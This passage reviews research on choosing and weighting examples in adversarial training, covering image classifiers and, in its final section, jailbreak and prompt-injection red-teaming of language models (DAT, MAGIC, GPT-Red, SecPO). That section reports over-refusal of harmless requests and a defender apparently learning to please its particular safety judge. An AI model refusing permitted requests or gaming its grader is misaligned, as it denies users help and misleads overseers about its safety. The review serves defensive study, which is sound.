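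In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed the confidence of a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, then repeated an attack that alters characters in words. Dividing the network's logits by a huge constant left its predictions unchanged but lowered its average confidence to 50.00007%. Accuracy under the attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Making the same network extremely overconfident raised accuracy under the attack to 65.6%.

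Neither change made the network more robust. Raina and colleagues think the attack failed because its edits to the input barely moved the probabilities, so it couldn't identify which edits were working. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when they rescaled the logits to a normal range before attacking. They recommend rescaling in every robustness test, and the logit-scaling attack on GAIRAT shows that rescaling can matter for images too.

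A model can memorise less and still be less robust than its accuracy under PGD suggests. On SVHN, DPLS raised accuracy by 23.7 points under PGD and by 6.8 under the stronger attack. Robustness did improve, but the gap in accuracy between the two attacks nearly doubled, from 17.7 points to 34.5.

Nobody seems to have made these measurements for Batch-in-Batch. Thin margins are a serious possibility with greedy selection. Its largest gain, 13.3 points on SVHN with N-FGSM training, was also measured under PGD. On the same dataset and network, but with PGD training, uniform label smoothing gained 13.3 points under PGD and only 3.2 under the stronger attack.

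## What does selection cost in clean accuracy and across classes?

An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and an adversarially trained one only about 83%. A better selection rule might recover the lost accuracy, except for any part that robustness makes unavoidable. For that part, a rule can at most change which images the model misclassifies.

### Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

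*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that some loss of clean accuracy is inevitable, because networks get part of their accuracy from features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily change. The paper proves this for an invented task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1.

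If 10,000 weak features each have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred at 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, a single feature predicts the class correctly only 51% of the time, but their average is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 hardly changes the strong feature but swaps the two centres of the weak ones, so their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

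If a classifier's clean error is $\delta$ and the strong feature is right with probability $p$, the theorem says that

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of clean inputs, and a classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of those cases. After the attack, most inputs look like those cases, and following the weak features gives the wrong answer. More data doesn't help, because the conflict between the features is part of the task.

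Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one of another class, defined as the largest difference in any colour value. The smallest distance was 0.212 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 54 levels out of 255, while the usual attack changes each value by at most eight levels.

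Suppose images of different classes always differ by at least $2r$, and a classifier picks the class with the closest possible member. Moving an image by up to $r$ leaves it within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so the prediction stays correct. For CIFAR-10, this would allow perfect accuracy under perturbations of up to 27/255.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every image that could belong to each class. The separation is also a weak condition, since two images meet it if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by 54 levels. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) makes the related point that many linear classifiers can separate such data accurately, but few can do so robustly.

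Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods, which generalise poorly. Their PGD-trained network classified 99.84% of clean CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed such gaps. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD-10 from 54.37% to 62.41%. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

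*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that the loss of clean accuracy can also come from having too little data, even when a perfect model exists and every training label is right. In the paper's simplest example, a linear model has three parameters, and training picks the smallest parameters that fit the data. Suppose the true parameters are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The fitted parameters are then (0, 0, 1). If training also includes a correctly labelled input (1, 1, 0), which stands in for a perturbed copy, the smallest parameters that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first parameter is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If test inputs have variance 1 along the first direction and 10 along the second, the squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. One more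 training input, such as (0, 1, 0), would remove the error.

On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. To address the gap, Raghunathan and colleagues propose *robust self-training*, in which an ordinary model labels extra images and the robust model trains on those too. This improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training at every training set size. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues found, most clearly on handwritten digits, that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few training images and hurt it when there were many.

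Leaderboard results support the view that data matters. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, trained with 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% clean accuracy, about as much as an ordinary ResNet-18. The same large network would probably score higher without adversarial training, which suggests that adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The finite-data argument suggests that selection could lower it too, because a rule that drops images leaves the network with fewer constraints on how it handles clean ones.

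### Moving the frontier or sliding along it

Whatever the theoretical limit on achieving both clean and robust accuracy, every current method has a setting that trades one for the other, such as β in TRADES. A method that gains two points of robust accuracy and loses one point of clean accuracy may therefore achieve no more than increasing β would.

A fair comparison plots clean accuracy against robust accuracy under one strong attack, preferably AutoAttack. Training the baseline at several settings gives a curve, the *frontier*. A method improves the tradeoff if its point lies beyond the frontier, but a point on the frontier could be matched by changing the baseline's settings. If a method clearly raises both accuracies, a single baseline point is enough to show an improvement over that baseline.

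Here is how some CIFAR-10 results from earlier sections fare. The changes are in percentage points.

| Method and baseline | Clean | Robust | Attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-in-Batch, greedy selection with N-FGSM | −1.1 | +2.3 | PGD-50 | Unknown without a curve |
| Friendly training with TRADES | +1.7 | −0.6 | PGD-20 | Probably a slide |
| Dropping the 10,000 hardest images | −2.5 | +1.6 | Adaptive auto attack | Probably a slide |
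| Softer labels for hard images (DPLS) | about 0 | +2.2 | Adaptive auto attack | Moves it |
| SOVR against equal weights | +0.3 | +1.4 | AutoAttack | Moves it slightly |
| GAIRAT against equal weights | −2.9 | −10.3 | AutoAttack | Falls inside it |
| TRADES with weight perturbation (AWP) | +0.7 | +3.1 | AutoAttack | Moves it |

The table leaves out doubly robust reweighting because judging a gain in robust accuracy this way requires the matching change in clean accuracy.

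Many recent papers replace the plot of clean against robust accuracy with a single number, either the plain mean of the two or their harmonic mean. This number can rise without any new method, just by trading one accuracy for the other. In the original TRADES experiments, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased the plain mean from 58.9 to 66.2.

### Images that serve accuracy and images that serve robustness

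Ge and colleagues tried to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by finding out which images each depends on. As in their experiment described earlier, they score each image by the average probability of its true class under attack. They call the lowest-scoring 30% of images *accuracy-crucial* and the highest-scoring 30% *robustness-crucial*. The low-scoring images are odd or hard even for people to recognise, while the high-scoring ones show their subject clearly.

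Ge and colleagues compared seven training methods on test images sorted in the same way. All had about 15% robust accuracy on the accuracy-crucial images and about 95% clean accuracy on the robustness-crucial ones. The methods differed mainly in clean accuracy on the first group and robust accuracy on the second, so those are the two quantities worth trying to improve. Simply raising the weight of the clean loss on accuracy-crucial images improved clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting.

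Their treatment changes the TRADES penalty instead. It ranks all $M$ training images from the lowest score to the highest and gives image $i$ the strength

$$\beta_i = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,\frac{\mathrm{rank}_i - 1}{M-1}.$$

With a range of 4 to 12, the hardest image gets a penalty strength of 4 and the easiest gets 12, roughly the reverse of GAIRAT's weighting. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

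| Dataset | TRADES, β = 6 | With a strength for each image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.12 / 48.17 | 82.09 / 48.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.73 / 23.10 | 55.51 / 23.42 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.35 / 19.12 | 51.40 / 20.58 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise on all three datasets, though mostly by less than a percentage point. Ge and colleagues also trained both versions at several strengths, and the whole trade-off curve between the two accuracies shifted outward under PGD-20.

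The same idea works in single-step training, where the easiest images get the longest attack steps. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean accuracy from 76.13% to 89.22%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 38.94% to 37.27%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline is an early checkpoint taken before catastrophic overfitting, while its own model could train for the full 100 epochs. When added to GradAlign, which already prevents catastrophic overfitting, the method raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 2.2.

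### RPAT: are hard images learned too thoroughly?

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, give a different account of hard images. They measured the mean squared difference between a ResNet-18's logits on a clean image and on its perturbed copy. In a network trained on clean images, this difference was larger when the perturbation fooled the network than when it didn't. After PGD training, it was smaller when the perturbation fooled the network. Wang and Liu conclude that the network has learned too well to ignore perturbations of hard images, and so can't use them to place the decision boundary correctly.

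A simpler explanation for the measurement is that images on which the network resists attack usually have large margins and therefore larger logits, which can change more. If all the logits for one image are twice as large as for another, the same relative change gives four times the squared difference. Dividing by the size of the logits would show whether the reversal is real.

Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty to the ordinary adversarial loss. It takes a point $\tilde{x}$ between the clean image $x$ and the perturbed copy $x'$, a fraction $a$ of the way along, and penalises

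$$\left\| \frac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{a} - \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{1-a} \right\|^2 ,$$

where $z$ denotes the logits. With $a = 0.5$, the default, the penalty is zero when the logits at the midpoint are the average of those at the ends. If the margin is 2 on the clean image and −1 on the copy, it should be 0.5 halfway. RPAT applies this to every image, so despite its motivation it is a smoothing method and doesn't select or weight anything.

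RPAT raises both clean and robust accuracy when added to plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, but with MART on the same dataset, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points. When added to ReBAT, a strong recent method that averages the network's weights, RPAT raised a WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%.

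Wang and Liu's comparison on the smaller PreActResNet-18 also shows the problem with averaging clean and robust accuracy. RPAT with ReBAT scored 82.63% clean and 51.00% robust, while an older method that combines distillation with weight averaging scored 84.06% and 49.82%. The older method has the higher arithmetic mean and RPAT with ReBAT has the higher harmonic mean, but neither is better on both clean and robust accuracy.

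### Robust Alignment: weaker attacks near the boundary

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the attack on only some training images. They chose images that the network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, can make it misclassify, and used the smaller limit when training on them. Robust accuracy barely changed and clean accuracy improved. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust. These results agree with Ge and colleagues' finding that defending the hardest images adds little robustness.

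RAAT combines the reduced limit with a consistency term. It makes two random crops or flips of an image, attacks both and blends the two perturbed copies. It then trains the network so that its prediction on the blend matches its predictions on the two unperturbed versions, blended in the same proportions. A second version, RAAT++, uses loss functions closer to MART's.

Both papers used the same ResNet-18 baselines. "Consistency training" in the table is an older method that trains the model to make similar predictions on the perturbed copies of two such versions of an image. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

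| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92 / 46.74 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 46.32 / 17.07 |
| PGD training with RPAT | 83.20 / 48.00 | 58.22 / 24.88 | 47.68 / 17.77 |
| Consistency training | 83.42 / 47.72 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 46.54 / 17.60 |
| Consistency training with RPAT | 84.12 / 48.98 | 60.33 / 26.31 | 49.74 / 18.84 |
| RAAT | 83.69 / 47.94 | 58.53 / 25.65 | 46.77 / 17.88 |
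| RAAT++ | 79.70 / 47.50 | 53.12 / 25.32 | 41.69 / 17.21 |

RAAT beats PGD training on both clean and robust accuracy, by about a point each on CIFAR-10. Its lead over consistency training is at most 0.3 points in every reported result, about the size of the spread between runs. Consistency training with RPAT, which Wang, Ye and colleagues leave out of their comparison, beats RAAT on both clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets. RAAT++ has the highest accuracy under PGD and C&W on CIFAR-10, but it is less accurate than RAAT under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is four points lower. The paper's summary of improvements uses the better of RAAT and RAAT++ for each measure, so no single model achieved all the gains it lists.

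The results are more favorable for a third version, which is built on ReBAT. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised ReBAT's accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% on clean images and from 50.72% to 51.65% under AutoAttack.

### Weighting images by a teacher's uncertainty

In *adversarial distillation*, a small "student" network trains on the predictions of a large robust "teacher" in place of the labels. More robust teachers ought to produce more robust students. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that they often don't. These are ResNet-18 students trained on CIFAR-10 with an existing distillation method:

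| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Transferable training images | Student's AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 98.1% | 52.21% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 67.7% | 50.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 14.9% | 41.08% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 19.9% | 44.07% |

An image is *transferable* if, when it is perturbed to attack the student, the teacher's prediction is at least as close to its prediction under an attack on the teacher itself as to its prediction on the clean image. The last teacher, Bartoldson and colleagues' network, resists most of the student's perturbations and still assigns nearly all the probability to the true class. Its predictions are therefore almost the same as ordinary labels, and the student overfits to them.

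Lee and Chung weight each image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the student's perturbed copy. With ten classes, a teacher that gives the true class 99% and splits the rest evenly produces a weight of 0.08. A teacher that gives two classes 60% and 30% and splits the rest evenly produces a weight of 1.11, about 14 times as much. EWAT also weights by entropy, but uses the predictions of the model being trained. Lee and Chung's teacher has fixed parameters, so the student can't change an image's weight by becoming less certain.

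Their method is called SAAD. A variant, SAAD-C, also trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, with more weight where the teacher is certain. With the most robust teacher, the results were:

| Student | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.70% | 46.46% |
| Best earlier distillation method (IGDM) | 84.75% | 44.94% |
| SAAD | 84.27% | 50.34% |
| SAAD-C | 85.54% | 50.14% |

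SAAD-C improves on IGDM by 0.8 and 5.2 points, one of the largest frontier shifts from any weighting scheme. Much of the gain probably comes from reduced robust overfitting, since SAAD cut the fall in PGD-20 accuracy between the best and last checkpoints from 5.44 points to 0.93.

Selection did worse than weighting. Training only on the transferable images gave 80.70% clean and 44.00% robust accuracy, compared with 84.28% and 44.42% for all images. Choosing a suitable teacher matters more than the weights. With a less robust teacher whose images mostly transfer, IGDM reached 52.55% under AutoAttack and SAAD reached 52.69%, both higher than SAAD's best result with the more robust teacher.

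### Why some classes lose more

An average over all images can hide large losses in particular classes. Sow and colleagues point out a large gap between the average and the weakest class on CIFAR-10, even though all its classes have equally many images. When classes resemble each other, as cats and dogs do, an attack doesn't have to move an image as far to cross the boundary between them. Suppose that each class follows a bell curve and the attack moves every input one standard deviation towards the boundary. Accuracy drops from 99.9% to 97.7% for a class centred three standard deviations from the boundary, and from 93% to 69% for one centred 1.5 away.

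Unequal class sizes make this much worse. Wentao Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 5,000 images from each of five CIFAR-10 classes and 50 from each of the other five. After ordinary training, average clean accuracy was about twice as high on the common classes as on the rare ones. After adversarial training, the ratio was about 16 to 1, and clean and robust accuracy were both zero on three of the rare classes.

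The obvious remedy is to weight the rare classes more heavily, but in their experiment with cats and horses this mostly moved accuracy from one class to the other. Their linear analysis explains why, and a one-dimensional version makes it concrete. Let two classes have bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 2 and −2, and let the first have 100 times as many examples. An attack that moves every input by 1.75 brings the centres to 0.25 and −0.25. The best boundary in each case gives these accuracies:

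| | Common class, equal weights | Rare class, equal weights | Both classes, rare class weighted 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9% | 80% | 98% |
| Under attack | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Without an attack, the weight lowers accuracy on the common class by two points. Under attack, it lowers it by 40, because the weight can only move the boundary and the two classes now overlap almost completely. Wentao Wang and colleagues therefore add a loss term that pushes the classes' internal features apart. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites a study in which adjusting class weights during training reduced overall performance on balanced data too.

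Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, change the attack instead of the weight. Their method, RobustLT, gives rare classes a larger perturbation limit in training, which pushes the boundary away from them and towards the common classes. If class $y$ makes up a share $P(y)$ of the data and the most common class is $K_y$ times as large, its limit is

$$\epsilon_y = (1-a)\,\epsilon + a\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{k} P(k)\sqrt{\log K_k}} .$$

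The average limit over all training images stays at ε. If two classes make up 90% and 10% of the data and $a = 0.1$, their limits are 7.2/255 and 15.2/255. The method also raises the limits gradually from zero early in training.

This seems to contradict Robust Alignment, which lowers the limit for vulnerable images. But an image can be vulnerable because it is odd or because its class is rare, and moving the boundary would help the rest of the class only in the second case.

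Lilin Zhang and colleagues tested RobustLT on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has ten times as many images as its smallest. On the 80% of classes with the fewest images, adding RobustLT to plain PGD training raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 13.28% to 16.32%. With AT-BSL, which builds class frequencies into the softmax and adds data augmentation, robust accuracy rose from 18.79% to 23.34%. Clean accuracy also improved in most cases. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a 50-fold imbalance, RobustLT raised average clean accuracy over all classes from 58.25% to 61.59% with plain PGD training. AT-BSL alone already reached 77.09%, and RobustLT added only half a point, so the softmax and the augmentation recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to imbalance.

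## How are adversarial prompts chosen for training language models?

For a language model, an adversarial example is usually a prompt that draws out a harmful answer, such as a dangerous request disguised as an innocent one. Developers train the model to refuse these prompts or answer them safely. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Another model normally judges whether an answer is harmful.

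Adversarial training can make a language model refuse harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*, and can lower its scores on tests of general ability such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These effects are the counterpart of lost clean accuracy. A model that refused every request would be useless, even though its attack success rate would be zero.

Words are discrete, so an attack can't adjust them in small steps as PGD adjusts pixels. Searching over words is slow, and Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, put the fastest gradient-based methods at about a minute of GPU time per example. *Continuous adversarial training* (CAT) avoids the search by shifting the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. If $y$ is a harmful answer to prompt $x$ and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a refusal, the attack looks for the shift δ that raises

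$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x+\delta)$$

the most, and training then lowers it. That still leaves the choice of prompts to start from.

### Prompts that naturally go with harmful answers

Adversarially trained models can resist elaborate attacks but still comply when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) attributes this to small, fixed sets of training prompts that cover little of natural language, and proposes distributional adversarial training (DAT).

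Let $q(x, y)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ and answer $y$ occur together in natural text. DAT aims to train on this distribution restricted to harmful answers. Sampling from it means drawing a harmful answer first and then a prompt to go with it, with probability

$$q(x \mid y) = \frac{q(x)\, q(y \mid x)}{q(y)} .$$

A prompt therefore gets more weight if it is common and tends to lead to the answer. Suppose a plainly worded request is a million times as common as a string of nonsense characters, but the nonsense is ten times as likely to produce the answer. The plain request still gets 100,000 times the weight.

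Hu and colleagues argue that a limited training budget should go to natural triggers because people are likely to use them. These triggers also tend to work on many models, since most models learn from much the same text, whereas a prompt optimised against one model often fails on others.

An ordinary language model writes answers to prompts. DAT needs the reverse, so it uses a *diffusion* language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage:

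1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, fix a harmful answer and generate 1,000 prompts that could have preceded it.
2. Run the prompts on the model to be defended, and let a judge model score how harmful its answers are.
3. Keep the 16 highest-scoring prompts for each behaviour, 1,600 in all.
4. Train on them with CAT, adding a penalty for changed predictions on ordinary conversations.

Step 3 resembles greedy selection in Batch-in-Batch, which keeps the copies that fool the model, except that DAT selects only once, before training. Hu and colleagues prove that if the diffusion model's prompts are distributed almost like natural ones, the average worst-case loss on them is close to the true average. Keeping the top 1.6% in step 3 changes the distribution, so the proof doesn't cover the prompts they use.

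These are the results for Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark. MixAT is an earlier method that adds word-level attacks to CAT. The second column gives the highest success rate among four attacks that don't use the diffusion model.

| Training | Four other attacks, highest | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of the five | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
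| None | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Diffusion-written prompts without CAT | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

DAT more than halves the success rate of the combined attacks, but nearly all of the gain is against prompts written by a diffusion model, as its own training prompts were. MixAT does at least as well against the other four attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combined rate is 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT, and the diffusion-written prompts again account for most of the difference. The five attacks don't include translation or past-tense rewording, so the results don't show whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it. DAT also lowers the share of harmless requests that the Qwen model answers, from 74.8% to 46.4%.

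The choice of prompts matters, at least under the diffusion attack. Hu and colleagues' model resisted 78% of attacks when trained on the 16 highest-scoring prompts per behaviour and 39% when trained on the 16 lowest-scoring ones, at equal compliance with harmless requests. Even training on only the top prompt per behaviour gave 46%. A random 16 would have been a more useful comparison than the lowest-scoring 16, which nobody would choose deliberately.

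### An attacker that trains alongside the defender

DAT's prompts stay the same while the model changes. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model that rewrites the prompts and keeps learning which rewrites work against the current defender.

The attacker model first trains on examples of 20 kinds of rewriting, because an ordinary model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. The defender and the attacker then take turns training for 15 steps each, starting from 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender produces four answers, and a judge model scores them. The defender gains 1 point for a safe answer and loses 1 for an unsafe one. It also gains half a point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses half a point for the opposite. Apart from a small term for correct formatting, the attacker's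 reward is the negative of the defender's.

The update rule also weights the prompts, although Wen and colleagues don't present it that way. It subtracts the average reward of the four answers from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. If every answer simply passes or fails and a share $s$ of them pass, the average size of the result is

$$2\sqrt{s(1-s)} .$$

This value is 1 when two of the four answers pass, 0.87 when one or three pass, and 0 when all pass or all fail. Training therefore concentrates on prompts that the defender handles inconsistently, which is a little like weighting images by their closeness to the decision boundary. Prompts on which the defender always fails get 0, whereas GAIRAT gives its largest weights to images that a model always gets wrong.

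MAGIC cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3% on one set of disguised requests. It helped much less against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. When an attacker could try ten strategies per request, at least one worked for 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9% before training.

The ablation shows what the moving attacker contributes. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model to GPT-4 Turbo on ordinary instructions.

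| Training | Attack success | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Defender alone, no rewriting | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Attacker without the initial training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

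Full MAGIC has the highest attack success of the four trained versions, but its advantage is that the defender stays helpful. This may just be a different point on the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Wen and colleagues would need to train each version at several reward settings to find out.

The choice of judge also matters, because Qwen3Guard scored both the answers in training and most of the tests. On 320 plain harmful requests, Qwen3Guard measured a 1.9% attack success rate against the trained defender, while GPT-4o measured 13.4%. Both had measured about 25% for the untrained model. The defender has probably learned, in part, to give answers that Qwen3Guard specifically rates as safe, much as models trained with GAIRAT learned to resist the specific attack used in training.

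*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from co-training. Defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust on held-out tests than those trained against fixed attackers. OpenAI trained its attacker against a varied population of defenders, on a scale comparable to the company's largest reinforcement learning runs, and used it in training GPT-5.6.

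However, a learning attacker may stop supplying useful examples. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much an attacker's prompts for the same request differed from one another. After 12 updates to the attacker, this variation had fallen to 89% of its original value with a learning defender and to 50% with a fixed one. Each figure comes from one run. Updating the defender delayed the loss of variation but didn't prevent it. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds, but its successes became less convincing, with their average rating falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5.

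Chen and colleagues find strong examples without training an attacker. They defend against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The model should ignore those instructions and carry on with the user's task. In each of 30 rounds, an off-the-shelf model proposes eight versions of an injection, and a judge picks the one that works best on the current version of the model being trained. Training then uses the best of the 240 versions.

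Three attacks not used in training succeeded against the resulting Llama-3.1-8B 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% for an earlier defence, and the model's general ability was unchanged. Part of the improvement came from a new loss function. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and the average success rate fell from 92.6% to 9.2%. At least for prompt injection, strong examples remain useful even when they aren't tailored to the weaknesses of the model being trained.

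### Coverage of safety-related features

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, use a *sparse autoencoder* to choose a varied set of prompts. It turns a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match a recognisable topic, such as biological weapons or copyright law. The prompt set is fixed, and they use ordinary fine-tuning, without attacking the model during training.

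A feature counts as safety-related if it is active more often on safety prompts than on general ones. Li and colleagues score it by the difference in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{1-p_{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{gen}}}{1-p_{\text{gen}}} .$$

A feature that is active on 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general prompts scores 3.0, while one that is active on 52% of safety prompts and 50% of general prompts scores 0.08. But the method uses the size of the score only to break ties, so comparing the raw frequencies would select the same features.

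The program then builds the set one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt that covers the most new safety features per word. Dividing by length keeps it from favouring long prompts, which activate more features. This gives 1,200 harmful prompts. Another 1,200 prompts are harmless. One model rewrites these until a safety filter wrongly flags them, while a second model checks that they are still harmless.

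Each cell gives the average unsafe rate on harmful requests, followed by the average refusal rate on harmless ones. The harmful prompts come from TRIDENT-Edge.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected set | 2,400 | 4.4% / 27.7% | 9.7% / 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random subset | 2,400 | 2.3% / 52.1% | 5.1% / 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% / 49.2% | 2.8% / 40.4% |
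| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% / 28.5% | 10.1% / 28.5% |

The selected set beats WildJailbreak on both safety and refusals with under 1% of the data. TRIDENT-Edge makes the models safer but much more prone to refuse. Most of the difference in refusals comes from its lack of harmless prompts, since training the Llama model on only the selected harmful prompts gave 2.1% on the safety measure and 56.5% on refusals.

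A separate test isolates the selection. Li and colleagues picked 1,200 harmful prompts from a related dataset in several ways and measured unsafe rates on two benchmarks, each with disguised and plain requests:

| Selection | S-Eval, disguised | S-Eval, plain | SALAD-Bench, disguised | SALAD-Bench, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.3% | 8.0% | 19.7% | 3.5% |
| Clusters of similar prompts | 24.4% | 7.5% | 17.8% | 2.7% |
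| Lowest coverage | 26.4% | 6.8% | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| Highest coverage | 16.9% | 9.3% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Highest coverage per word | 17.3% | 6.4% | 10.0% | 2.2% |

Choosing prompts for coverage helps a good deal with disguised requests. For plain requests, deliberately choosing prompts with the lowest coverage works almost as well as the best method. The test doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless requests, so the safer models may also refuse more of them.

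### Which ideas carry over from image classifiers?

The most direct test weights prompts by loss. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give each prompt a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/r}$, where $\ell$ is its adversarial loss. They recompute or learn $r$ during training. Sow and colleagues used the same kind of weighting for images. CAPO, in the table, is related to CAT and trains on pairs of safe and harmful answers.

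| Model and base method | Attack success, equal weights | Attack success, weighted | Harmless queries answered, equal weights | Harmless queries answered, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90% | 100% |

The first row is a real improvement, while the second and third improve safety but produce many refusals. The tests use only 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless queries, so the differences in the last row amount to a few prompts. Very uneven weights made the Mistral model less robust, as did a fixed $r$, which in one setting gave 53.6% attack success, worse than no weighting.

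The new loss in SecPO is also a form of weighting. Chen and colleagues show that, for each example, its gradient has the same direction as the standard loss's gradient and differs only in size. In effect, the new loss subtracts more from an example's margin the further the injection shifts the undefended model towards the wrong answer. The undefended model never changes, so the model being trained can't shrink this adjustment as it learns. Training therefore continues on the most sensitive examples after the standard loss would have nearly stopped updating the model on them. This cut attack success by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

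DAT also borrows the use of synthetic training data from the most robust image classifiers. Nobody seems to have tested whether language models benefit from a separate perturbation limit for each prompt, from stopping the attack at the first harmful answer, or from softer targets on hard prompts. It is also unclear whether memorising unusual prompts causes robust overfitting, as it may with images.

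Such tests would be easier to interpret with a common standard like AutoAttack. DAT's 36% and MAGIC's 2.3% come from different models, requests, attacks and judges, so they are not evidence that either method is better.
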